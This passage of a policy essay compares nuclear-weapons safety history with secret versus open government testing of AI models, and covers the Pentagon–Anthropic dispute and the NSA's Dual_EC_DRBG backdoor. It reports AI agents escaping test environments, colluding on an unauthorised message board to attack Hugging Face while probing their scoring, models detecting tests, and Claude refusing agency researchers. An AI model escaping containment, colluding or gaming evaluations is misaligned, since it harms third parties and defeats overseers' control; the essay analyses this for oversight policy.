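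In 1958, before the crash, the Joint Chiefs had called the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion "negligible", although new bombs came with their nuclear material sealed inside and SAC wanted some of its aircraft armed at all times. Strauss, still chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, correctly warned that crashes could scatter plutonium. In 1959 Carl Carlson, a physicist at Sandia, wrote that safety was a matter of "playing percentages" as long as weapons had to be ready for use. He had struggled to get accident reports from the armed services and wanted them to share the data routinely.

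General Power wanted a "point of balance" between safety and quick reaction. But in February 1959 he had also suggested, for operational reasons, removing the cords that later pulled out the pins at Goldsboro. A programme to remove them was under way when the aircraft crashed there.

### Three decades of repairs

Officials learned slowly from the accidents. SAC kept flying armed bombers around the clock until one crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). That crash and one in Spain two years earlier both scattered plutonium, but neither caused a nuclear explosion. In the late 1960s, safety officials set a new standard that an arsenal of 10,000 weapons should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accidental nuclear explosion.

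By the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers had concluded that nobody could show whether older weapons met the standard after a crash or fire. They identified four types that needed urgent attention. Senior officials reasoned that because no weapon had exploded by accident, there was time for more studies and gradual replacement. The Defense Department accepted the engineers' recommendations in principle in 1979, but Sandia was still worried about the same four types in 1986.

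The House Armed Services Committee eventually sought an outside opinion from three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, whose panel reported in December 1990. New computer models had shown that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was higher for some weapons than experts had believed. Only about half the arsenal had the modern electrical safety system, which had been available since the 1970s, and about a quarter had explosives designed not to go off in a crash or fire.

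The Drell panel was particularly concerned about the Navy's Trident II missile. Its warheads, which contained ordinary high explosive, sat around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. Navy planners and weapon designers had accepted these features to save weight and space, which improved the missile's range and payload. The panel wanted safety to take priority over range and payload, and recommended a review of the design.

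Civilians and military officers both helped change US nuclear policy in the early 1990s. In June 1990 Secretary of Defense Dick Cheney took a short-range nuclear missile off Strategic Air Command (SAC) alert bombers after the directors of the weapons laboratories raised concerns about its safety. In 1991 General Lee Butler, SAC's last commander, went through the war plan and removed thousands of targets, building on a review started by Franklin Miller, a civilian Pentagon official. President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert that September.

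### Sagan and the high-reliability view

The political scientist Scott Sagan used American nuclear operations to test two theories of accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who had studied "high-reliability" organisations that did dangerous work with very few serious failures. They found four common features: leaders who made safety a priority, backup systems and people, a strong shared culture in which people on the spot had authority to act, and constant learning from practice and mistakes. One of their main examples was the flight deck of a military aircraft carrier, where even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

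The other theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, is that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and leave little time to correct an error. Sagan added organisational politics to this theory. Units have goals besides safety, protect themselves from blame, and may hide the mistakes that everyone needs to learn from.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 should have brought out the best in the people running these forces. Sagan found several incidents that could have become much worse:

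- A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on a fence, which was apparently a bear. Faulty wiring at a Wisconsin base turned the resulting alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.
- The Air Force went ahead with a scheduled test launch of a long-range missile in California while crews were putting nuclear warheads on others at the same base.
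- Radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading for Florida. They had confused a training tape with a real attack as a satellite came into view.

Backup systems could also create new dangers. SAC kept an armed bomber near the early warning radar in Greenland so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station. The bomber that crashed in 1968 was on this mission. If its bombs had exploded, they could have destroyed the radar and been mistaken for an attack.

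La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had set up a straw man. The Berkeley researchers had described how some organisations kept failures rare and had never claimed that good management could eliminate them. Sagan's evidence is also biased towards failures, because organisations usually record close calls but not uneventful days. The lack of an accidental explosion, though, is weaker evidence for the high-reliability view than it may seem. If the yearly chance had been 1%, there would still have been about a 60% chance of getting through 50 years without one. Sagan makes a strong case that the risk was higher than the commanders believed, but nobody can tell from the record how high it was.

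### Would officers start a war?

Sagan extended his argument to other countries in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), a debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. He expected professional soldiers to favour preventive war, neglect the protection of their weapons and follow routines that cause accidents, unless civilians kept them in check. He thought the spread of nuclear weapons was dangerous because many new nuclear states would have weak civilian control or none.

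Waltz replied that Sagan paid too much attention to organisations and too little to the situation their leaders faced. A government doesn't need to be sophisticated about strategy to see that nuclear retaliation could destroy it. A small arsenal is enough to deter an attack, and Waltz thought it would be easier to look after than the huge American and Soviet ones. He also doubted that soldiers were keener on war than civilians.

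Richard Betts had studied that last question in *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), which examined American decisions on the use of force after 1945. He found that senior officers were generally no more eager than civilian advisers to intervene, but were more willing to escalate once a war had begun. Their advice carried the most weight when they opposed using force.

Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi reached a similar conclusion with statistics in *Choosing Your Battles* (2004). The United States was less likely to start a military dispute when more of its political leaders were veterans, but more likely to use a lot of force in the disputes it did start. This pattern fits the SIOP quite well. American generals did not launch a nuclear war when they had the advantage, and some civilians were interested in a first strike. But SAC officers had prepared for a war that would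 escalate almost completely from the first hour.

Waltz's argument explains why leaders avoid deliberate nuclear war better than it justifies dismissing accidents, because a switch can fail however much everyone fears retaliation. The argument also depends on a threat that AI may not provide, since a government that loses control of a model would not necessarily have an enemy whose retaliation it could foresee.

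### Military habits and the effects of secrecy

Some of these failures stemmed from the military's purpose. SAC's job was to be sure of destroying the enemy, so its planners dealt with uncertainty by adding weapons. Crews had to be ready within minutes, which made every lock and safety device a possible obstacle. The plan also helped SAC argue for a larger force. Admiral Roy Johnson, a former deputy director of the planning staff, said that overkill had built up SAC's prestige and created the need for a bigger budget.

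Other failures are also common in civilian organisations. State Department officials also explained nuclear war to their superiors mainly in terms of blast. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept its updated study of reactor accidents from the public for years. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, managers at NASA, a civilian agency, had come to accept damage to the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets because earlier flights had returned safely. Pentagon officials reasoned similarly about the four urgent weapon types.

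Secrecy made such mistakes harder to correct. The planners created a special category of classified information for the SIOP, and Burr thinks it possible that no civilian official has ever seen the complete plan. Some critics still had access to secret material, among them Kistiakowsky, the admirals, Sandia's engineers and the Drell panel, none of whom worked for the head of SAC. Sandia's engineers knew about the most urgent safety problems more than a decade before Congress appointed the panel, but they had no power to make the Defense Department fix them.

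## Secret or open assessment while the risks are disputed

The people who found the worst faults in American nuclear planning had access to secrets, and the public usually learned of those faults years later. Governments now face a similar choice between secret and open testing of AI. Supporters of secrecy think publishing an assessment helps attackers. Opponents think secrecy stops outsiders from noticing the testers' mistakes, which is a bigger problem when nobody is sure the testers are looking for the right thing.

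### The halt to CAISI's publications

About a week after the President signed Executive Order 14409, news emerged that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. The instruction partly reflected a dispute over authority. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more say over evaluations, and others complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House praised Cairncross but did not explain the halt.

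CAISI kept testing models internally. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government restricted access to it in June, and that the results had little influence on the decision. Because the results are secret, outsiders can't tell whether they supported the restriction or whether officials ignored them.

Two months later, some Democrats in Congress began asking questions. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 13 August and asked for the specific justification for the halt. Most of his letter concerned a narrower issue, which was that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda. The administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

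The halt was not total. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment covered only hacking and did not name the American models in its main comparisons. CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of an earlier Moonshot model also covered software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics.

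In October the data company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark that it had developed with CAISI. On 24 November CAISI asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a user. CAISI is again publishing work on methods, but none of these publications is its own assessment of a new American model.

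### The seven-page framework

The testing framework itself is also secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested it in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies took part and what law authorised it. The first release ran to 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that nearly all the useful content was blacked out.

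On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a small website that works from court papers, lists them. One is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and 28 are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government says that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists.

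Some of this secrecy seems to be a choice rather than a legal requirement. In September, a White House spokesperson said officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The spokesperson did not specify in that remark which material was unclassified. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

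### What publication gives away

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. Developers can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score without much changing what it can do. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI gives this reason for withholding questions.

Secrecy can also protect the government's methods. Hickok, who opposes the NSA's role, accepts that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. A published threshold might tempt a developer to aim just below it.

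Published assessment results can help attackers even without technical detail, because they show which model to use. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, and Moonshot was due to release the model's weights within four days. But defenders read the same finding, and they needed the warning more, since attackers could have discovered the weakness by trying the model.

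Secret assessments are hard to correct. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. Hickok adds that even some of the developers, and many security staff at companies that run critical infrastructure, may not learn the results because they lack clearances, although the testing is supposed to help them.

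Secrecy can also cost American AI companies sales. In August, five Democratic senators warned that customers who fear sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models may choose Chinese ones, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. If they did, a secret process would protect fewer users.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, saw "a lot of sense" in finding and fixing software flaws before a powerful model becomes widely available, but he told Engadget that he worried about an opaque procedure (*Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order*). His position is compatible with keeping test questions secret, because a government can explain its criteria and reasons without publishing the questions.

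### A threshold contains a risk model

Suppose a government tests two models on hacking tasks and applies its safeguards to any model that completes at least half of them. The first model completes 60% and always stays within its instructions. The second completes 40%, but it breaks out of its test environment when that makes a task easier. The safeguards would apply only to the first model. That is sensible if the main danger is criminals with a capable assistant, but if the main danger is loss of control, they should apply to the second model instead.

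A cyber benchmark has some relevance to loss of control, because a model needs some hacking skill to escape from a secure system. But testers can't learn from a hacking score whether a model would try to escape, whether it could help someone make a toxin, or how well it could persuade people.

Scale AI's benchmark has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. Roughly 30 models answered about half of them correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models often recognised that a question might be dangerous and answered anyway. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but they did not find that pattern, a result that a hacking test would not have revealed.

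The public knows that the NSA's threshold concerns cyber capability, so anyone can object to that choice. But outsiders can't see how the NSA interprets the threshold. The secret tests might measure only whether a model completes an attack, or they might also record whether it attacked something it was told to leave alone. The second design would provide much more evidence about control, but critics can't ask for it if they don't know whether the NSA already uses it.

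### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which develops open-source AI models and tools, is a good test of these arguments. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had left an isolated test environment, reached the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* calls the attack the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI.

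OpenAI then let in three outside reviewers, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

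With a good capability score, OpenAI would have known beforehand that its agents could probably break out of a weak enclosure and into another company's network, which would have been a strong reason to build a better enclosure. But agents with the same score might have stayed inside. The score measures only capability, one of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues list for a severe loss of control. The other two are a tendency to misbehave and the opportunity.

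OpenAI could have learned more about the tendency through behavioural testing. Testers might give agents a task that is easier to complete by cheating, deliberately leave a weakness in a harmless copy of the system, and review everything the agents do. To find the coordination, though, they would probably have had to run many agents at once and give them a way to communicate. Even a well-designed test could mislead, since some models can detect when they are being tested.

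One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was surprising and "a major warning shot". If a specialist in AI risk did not expect it, government testers can't count on having the right test ready.

Some facts could come only from an investigation after an incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks an independent inquiry should establish. Investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, such as training that had rewarded the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned remedy would remove it. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts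 sooner.

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look. Twenty-three House members then complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. There is a case for showing full logs only to trusted reviewers, because they might contain working attack methods, but that doesn't justify withholding a general account of what went wrong.

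CAISI's silence probably made little difference to the attack itself, because even a published hacking score would not have measured what turned out to matter most.

### What Britain published

AISI published detailed results throughout 2026. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person about 20 hours, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts.

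By July the two best models had completed the same simulation in six and seven out of ten attempts, according to the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Because AISI had published its earlier results, outsiders could see how quickly models were improving.

AISI also released its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from it in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that the gap in hacking ability between the two had shrunk during the year. The comparison cited internal AISI tests from 2025, so AISI had kept some results back and used them later.

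The Kimi K3 assessment gave scores, a description of the tests and a list of their limits. The simulated network has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route that its designers deliberately built in. So a model that finishes the simulation might still fail against a well-defended company. The testers also used private benchmarks, whose tasks they did not publish, and included no instructions that an attacker could follow.

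Several groups used AISI's work. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Khanna quoted the joint assessment when he asked the Commerce Department what it would do about Kimi K3. Attackers could also read AISI's findings, and would be unlikely to disclose that they had used them.

Khanna's letter also contains an example of what outsiders can add. In August a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. The July assessment measured the model's hacking skill and the weakness of its safeguards but didn't report this behaviour. One example doesn't show how often outsiders find something important. The model's developer had also planned to let anyone download it, which would give access to people who could misuse the model as well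 as to reviewers.

### How much do extra reviewers help?

Suppose, for illustration, that testers have overlooked a hazard and each reviewer has a 5% chance of spotting it. If reviewers work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of reviewers. Three reviewers with clearances would therefore have a 14% chance of finding the hazard, while 30 reviewers in an open assessment would have a 79% chance.

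That estimate overstates the benefit of openness, because reviewers share blind spots. They attend the same conferences and learn the same methods, much as nuclear planners all learned to calculate blast and leave out fire. Suppose half of all hazards are in a blind spot shared by every reviewer, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of finding any other hazard. A reviewer's average chance of finding a hazard is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 30 reviewers finds it is now only 48%.

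Cleared reviewers may also know more. If secret intelligence raised their average chance of success to 20% but left their shared blind spots unchanged, at least one of three reviewers would succeed 39% of the time.

| Assumption | 3 cleared reviewers | 30 open reviewers | Gain from openness, in points (from unrounded figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works independently, with a 5% chance each | 14% | 79% | 64 |
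| Reviewers can't see half of all hazards | 14% | 48% | 34 |
| The same, but cleared reviewers average 20% | 39% | 48% | 9 |

The net benefit of openness is the gain minus the expected harm from disclosure. Suppose finding the hazard in time would prevent 100 units of harm, and publication has a 20% chance of enabling an attack that does 100 units. The expected harm from publication is then 20 units. Openness is still better in the first two cases, but secrecy is better in the third.

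Publishing reduces harm only if testers have missed a hazard and someone fixes it once it is found. If the chance of both is 50%, the gains fall to 32, 17 and 4, and secrecy becomes the better choice in the second case too. Testers are more likely to have overlooked something when experts disagree about the danger, so the disagreement that makes AI policy difficult also strengthens the case for publishing.

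Secrecy is the better choice when readers could use the information for an attack straight away, repairs are slow, and insiders know much more than outsiders. A new way to break into common routers would meet all three conditions. Openness is better for a debate about whether a test of loss of control measures the right behaviour, because many of the experts work outside government and an attacker would learn little from it.

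The calculation also assumes that 30 competent people will look, which publishing a document doesn't guarantee. Reading about a model is also a poor substitute for testing it.

### Options between secret and public

A government can give different people access to different parts of an assessment. One reasonable division would be:

| Part of the assessment | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and working attacks | Government testers and cleared outside reviewers | While the tests are in use |
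| Exact threshold | The same people, and the developer's cleared staff | Before testing |
| Dangers covered and general method | Everyone | Before testing |
| Scores | The developer at once, then everyone | After repairs, or by a fixed date |
| Reasons for a decision | Everyone, with a classified annex for Congress | With the decision |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using outside reviewers who already have security clearances. They would come from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for funding. The agencies would still make the final decision. But the Defense Department pays for much of these centres' work, so their staff may miss the same problems it does. A panel that also included university researchers and foreign testers would be harder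 to set up but probably more useful.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. Publishing them would reveal nothing about how the NSA tests models, and rejected companies would at least know what to improve.

Unclassified summaries would take little work to produce. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, a format Congress already uses. But a summary could leave out whatever is embarrassing. Wijk and colleagues addressed this by stating at the start of their report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they said so. A cleared reviewer could sign a similar statement for the NSA. However, OpenAI gave its three reviewers a total of six days on site, and a government reviewer would need longer and a right to return.

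Delayed publication works well for flaws that someone can fix. It is less useful for other results, because a late assessment may describe a model that few people still use. A delay also needs an end date. Officials finished the framework in August, yet CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to the Associated Press.

Experiments could settle part of the dispute. A government could plant known mistakes in several evaluations, give the evaluations to a team with security clearances and to a larger open group, and count how many mistakes each finds. It could compare models' scores on published and unpublished questions to measure how much publication spoils a test. Investigators of real attacks could record whether the attackers had relied on a published assessment.

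The most useful figure would be the number of serious incidents involving models that the NSA had tested and judged to be below its threshold. A high number would suggest that the threshold is based on a wrong, or at least incomplete, account of the danger. An inspector with a security clearance could publish the count each year without revealing the threshold.

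## Conflicts of interest and abuse of power

Inspectors who record an agency's mistakes need protection from the people who made those mistakes. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

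Any overseer of AI will have interests besides safety. The Department of Defense buys AI, the NSA breaks into foreign networks, and the White House can fire CAISI's directors at any time.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version for national security work. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon gave Anthropic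 a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who later became a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

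Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs, to get Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused the new terms.

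On 27 February the President told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even if unrelated to defence. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei, apparently with a new draft contract, and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

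Congress created the supply chain label for use against hostile suppliers. According to the legal affairs site Lawfare, the only publicly reported earlier use was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. Lin also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism, and that officials should have let it respond before acting. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

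The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under this law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought the possible financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during a war.

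The same court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

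The two courts also viewed the evidence differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two episodes, one in which Claude refused to answer researchers at an agency and one in which Anthropic said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what appear to be the same episodes much less serious. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

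Both rulings stand for now. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and defence contract work, but Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the designation under the first law (National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). In October the department confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

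### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that, in a democracy, decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a summary of the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. The institute adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter an important technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk for military operations even if it means no harm.

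Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a more practical version that Michael gave on television in November. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". He listed more limits than the two in Lin's account. He also told her court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a limit. A commander could hardly plan an attack that depended on such a call.

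Amodei agreed that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. He defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare as an engineering matter, saying Claude could not yet do it reliably and a mistake could be very grave. He objected to mass surveillance mainly because existing laws were not written for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

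The democratic argument is stronger against the limit on surveillance. If the law is out of date, Congress can change it, and nobody elected Anthropic to do so. The argument has less force against a warning about reliability, which is the kind of warning a manufacturer should give a customer. In either case, the right to decide on military operations does not obviously include a right to one company's product, and Hegseth himself told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

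That answer becomes weaker as the military grows more dependent on a particular model. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that American forces used Claude through Palantir's Maven system to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. A supplier that pulled out during such a campaign would have real influence over it. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has it, but the company could still refuse to supply the next one.

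### The customer as safety supervisor

The department's own regulations require the Under Secretary for Intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under the first law. The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael had spent the previous three months negotiating the contract with Anthropic, so he was judging the danger posed by a company he was bargaining with. He treated its conduct in the bargaining as part of that danger, writing that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms and grew again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

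This is a bad sign for the department as a safety supervisor, whichever court was right about the law. A tester needs developers to tell it frankly what their models can't do safely. Companies that watched Anthropic lose its contracts now have a reason to keep quiet about those limits, at least when the tester and the customer belong to the same department. Michael's work on incident reporting for the Super Intelligence Force raises the same problem.

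The dispute is weaker evidence about the NSA. According to news reports in April, the agency had started using Anthropic's Mythos while its parent department was calling the company a security risk. The NSA's staff may have judged the model on its merits, or they may just have needed it. Military buyers also have good reasons to care about safety, since soldiers can die when equipment fails. The department would probably be strict about whether a model obeys its users, but it has less reason to ask what those users might do with it.

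### How the NSA weakened an encryption standard

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. A flaw that only the NSA knows about can help it break in, so the agency has a reason to leave the flaw unfixed. The clearest case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for producing random numbers.

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. In 2006 NIST, now CAISI's parent body, published a standard with four ways of generating them. Dual_EC_DRBG came from the NSA and used two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. On such a curve, multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is practically impossible. In outline, the generator and its weakness work as follows:

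1. The generator holds a secret number, s. It multiplies Q by s and outputs part of the result, leaving out 16 bits.
2. It multiplies P by s to get its next secret number.
3. Suppose an eavesdropper knows a number d for which P = dQ. The eavesdropper sees one output, tries all 65,536 possible values of the missing bits, and uses the next output to tell which is right. This reveals the point sQ.
4. Multiplying that point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, and therefore the next secret number. The eavesdropper can now predict everything the generator will produce.

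An outsider can't calculate d, but whoever chooses the two points can choose d first. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a cryptography conference in August 2007, without accusing anyone. NIST kept the generator for six more years. In September 2013 *The New York Times* reported, from documents Edward Snowden had leaked, that the NSA had written the standard and pushed for its adoption. That month NIST advised people to stop using the generator, which it withdrew in April 2014. Nobody has published proof that the NSA kept d.

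Other attackers can also exploit weaknesses like this. In December 2015 the network equipment company Juniper disclosed that intruders had tampered with the software of its firewalls, which used the same generator. Researchers worked out that someone had replaced the firewalls' Q with another point in 2012, presumably to read the traffic.

The office of the Director of National Intelligence defended the NSA after the 2013 reports, saying that the agencies would not be doing their job if they did not try to counter their adversaries' use of encryption. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop Dual_EC_DRBG after the 2007 warning was "regrettable", but he defended its wider work on standards. The NSA has also strengthened standards. In the 1970s it influenced the design of a government cipher, and many people suspected a back door. When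 academics discovered a powerful new method of attack around 1990, the cipher turned out to resist it unusually well. However, the NSA had also favoured a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trial and error.

NIST's civilian status did not prevent any of this, because the agency relied on the NSA's expertise. In 2014, outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. OpenAI's proposal that security agencies lend staff to CAISI carries a similar risk if CAISI has too few experts of its own to check their work.

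### Keeping software flaws secret

When the NSA finds a flaw in ordinary software, it can tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The government decides through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules it published in 2017. Officials from several departments weigh how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence. Commerce and Homeland Security take part, but the NSA runs the secretariat.

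According to *The Washington Post*, the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Thieves obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the agency. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. In May someone used it to spread the WannaCry program, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

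In its defense, the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and affected products made or used in the United States. That figure does not show whether the agency used those flaws before reporting them, and the flaws it withheld may have been the most dangerous. The government later reported disclosing 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year but did not reveal how many it kept secret.

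Keeping a flaw secret is safer if nobody else is likely to find it. A 2017 RAND study of one collection of secret flaws estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of them within a year. Harvard researchers put the yearly rate at 15% to 20% for flaws in several common products. If these rates stayed constant, the chance that someone else would find a given flaw within five years would be about 25% using RAND's estimate and 56% using Harvard's lower one.

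Models like Mythos probably push those rates up. If a new model finds a flaw during a government test, a rival's model may find the same one a few months later, which strengthens the case for quick disclosure. The tester's conflict of interest also gets worse, because a test of hacking ability can produce a list of working attacks as well as a score, and a spy agency may want the list more.

### CAISI's directors and civilian obedience

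In April 2026 a former Anthropic researcher became director of CAISI, arguably a conflict of interest because he would have been testing his former employer's models. Within days the White House asked him to resign, and some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. In May the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

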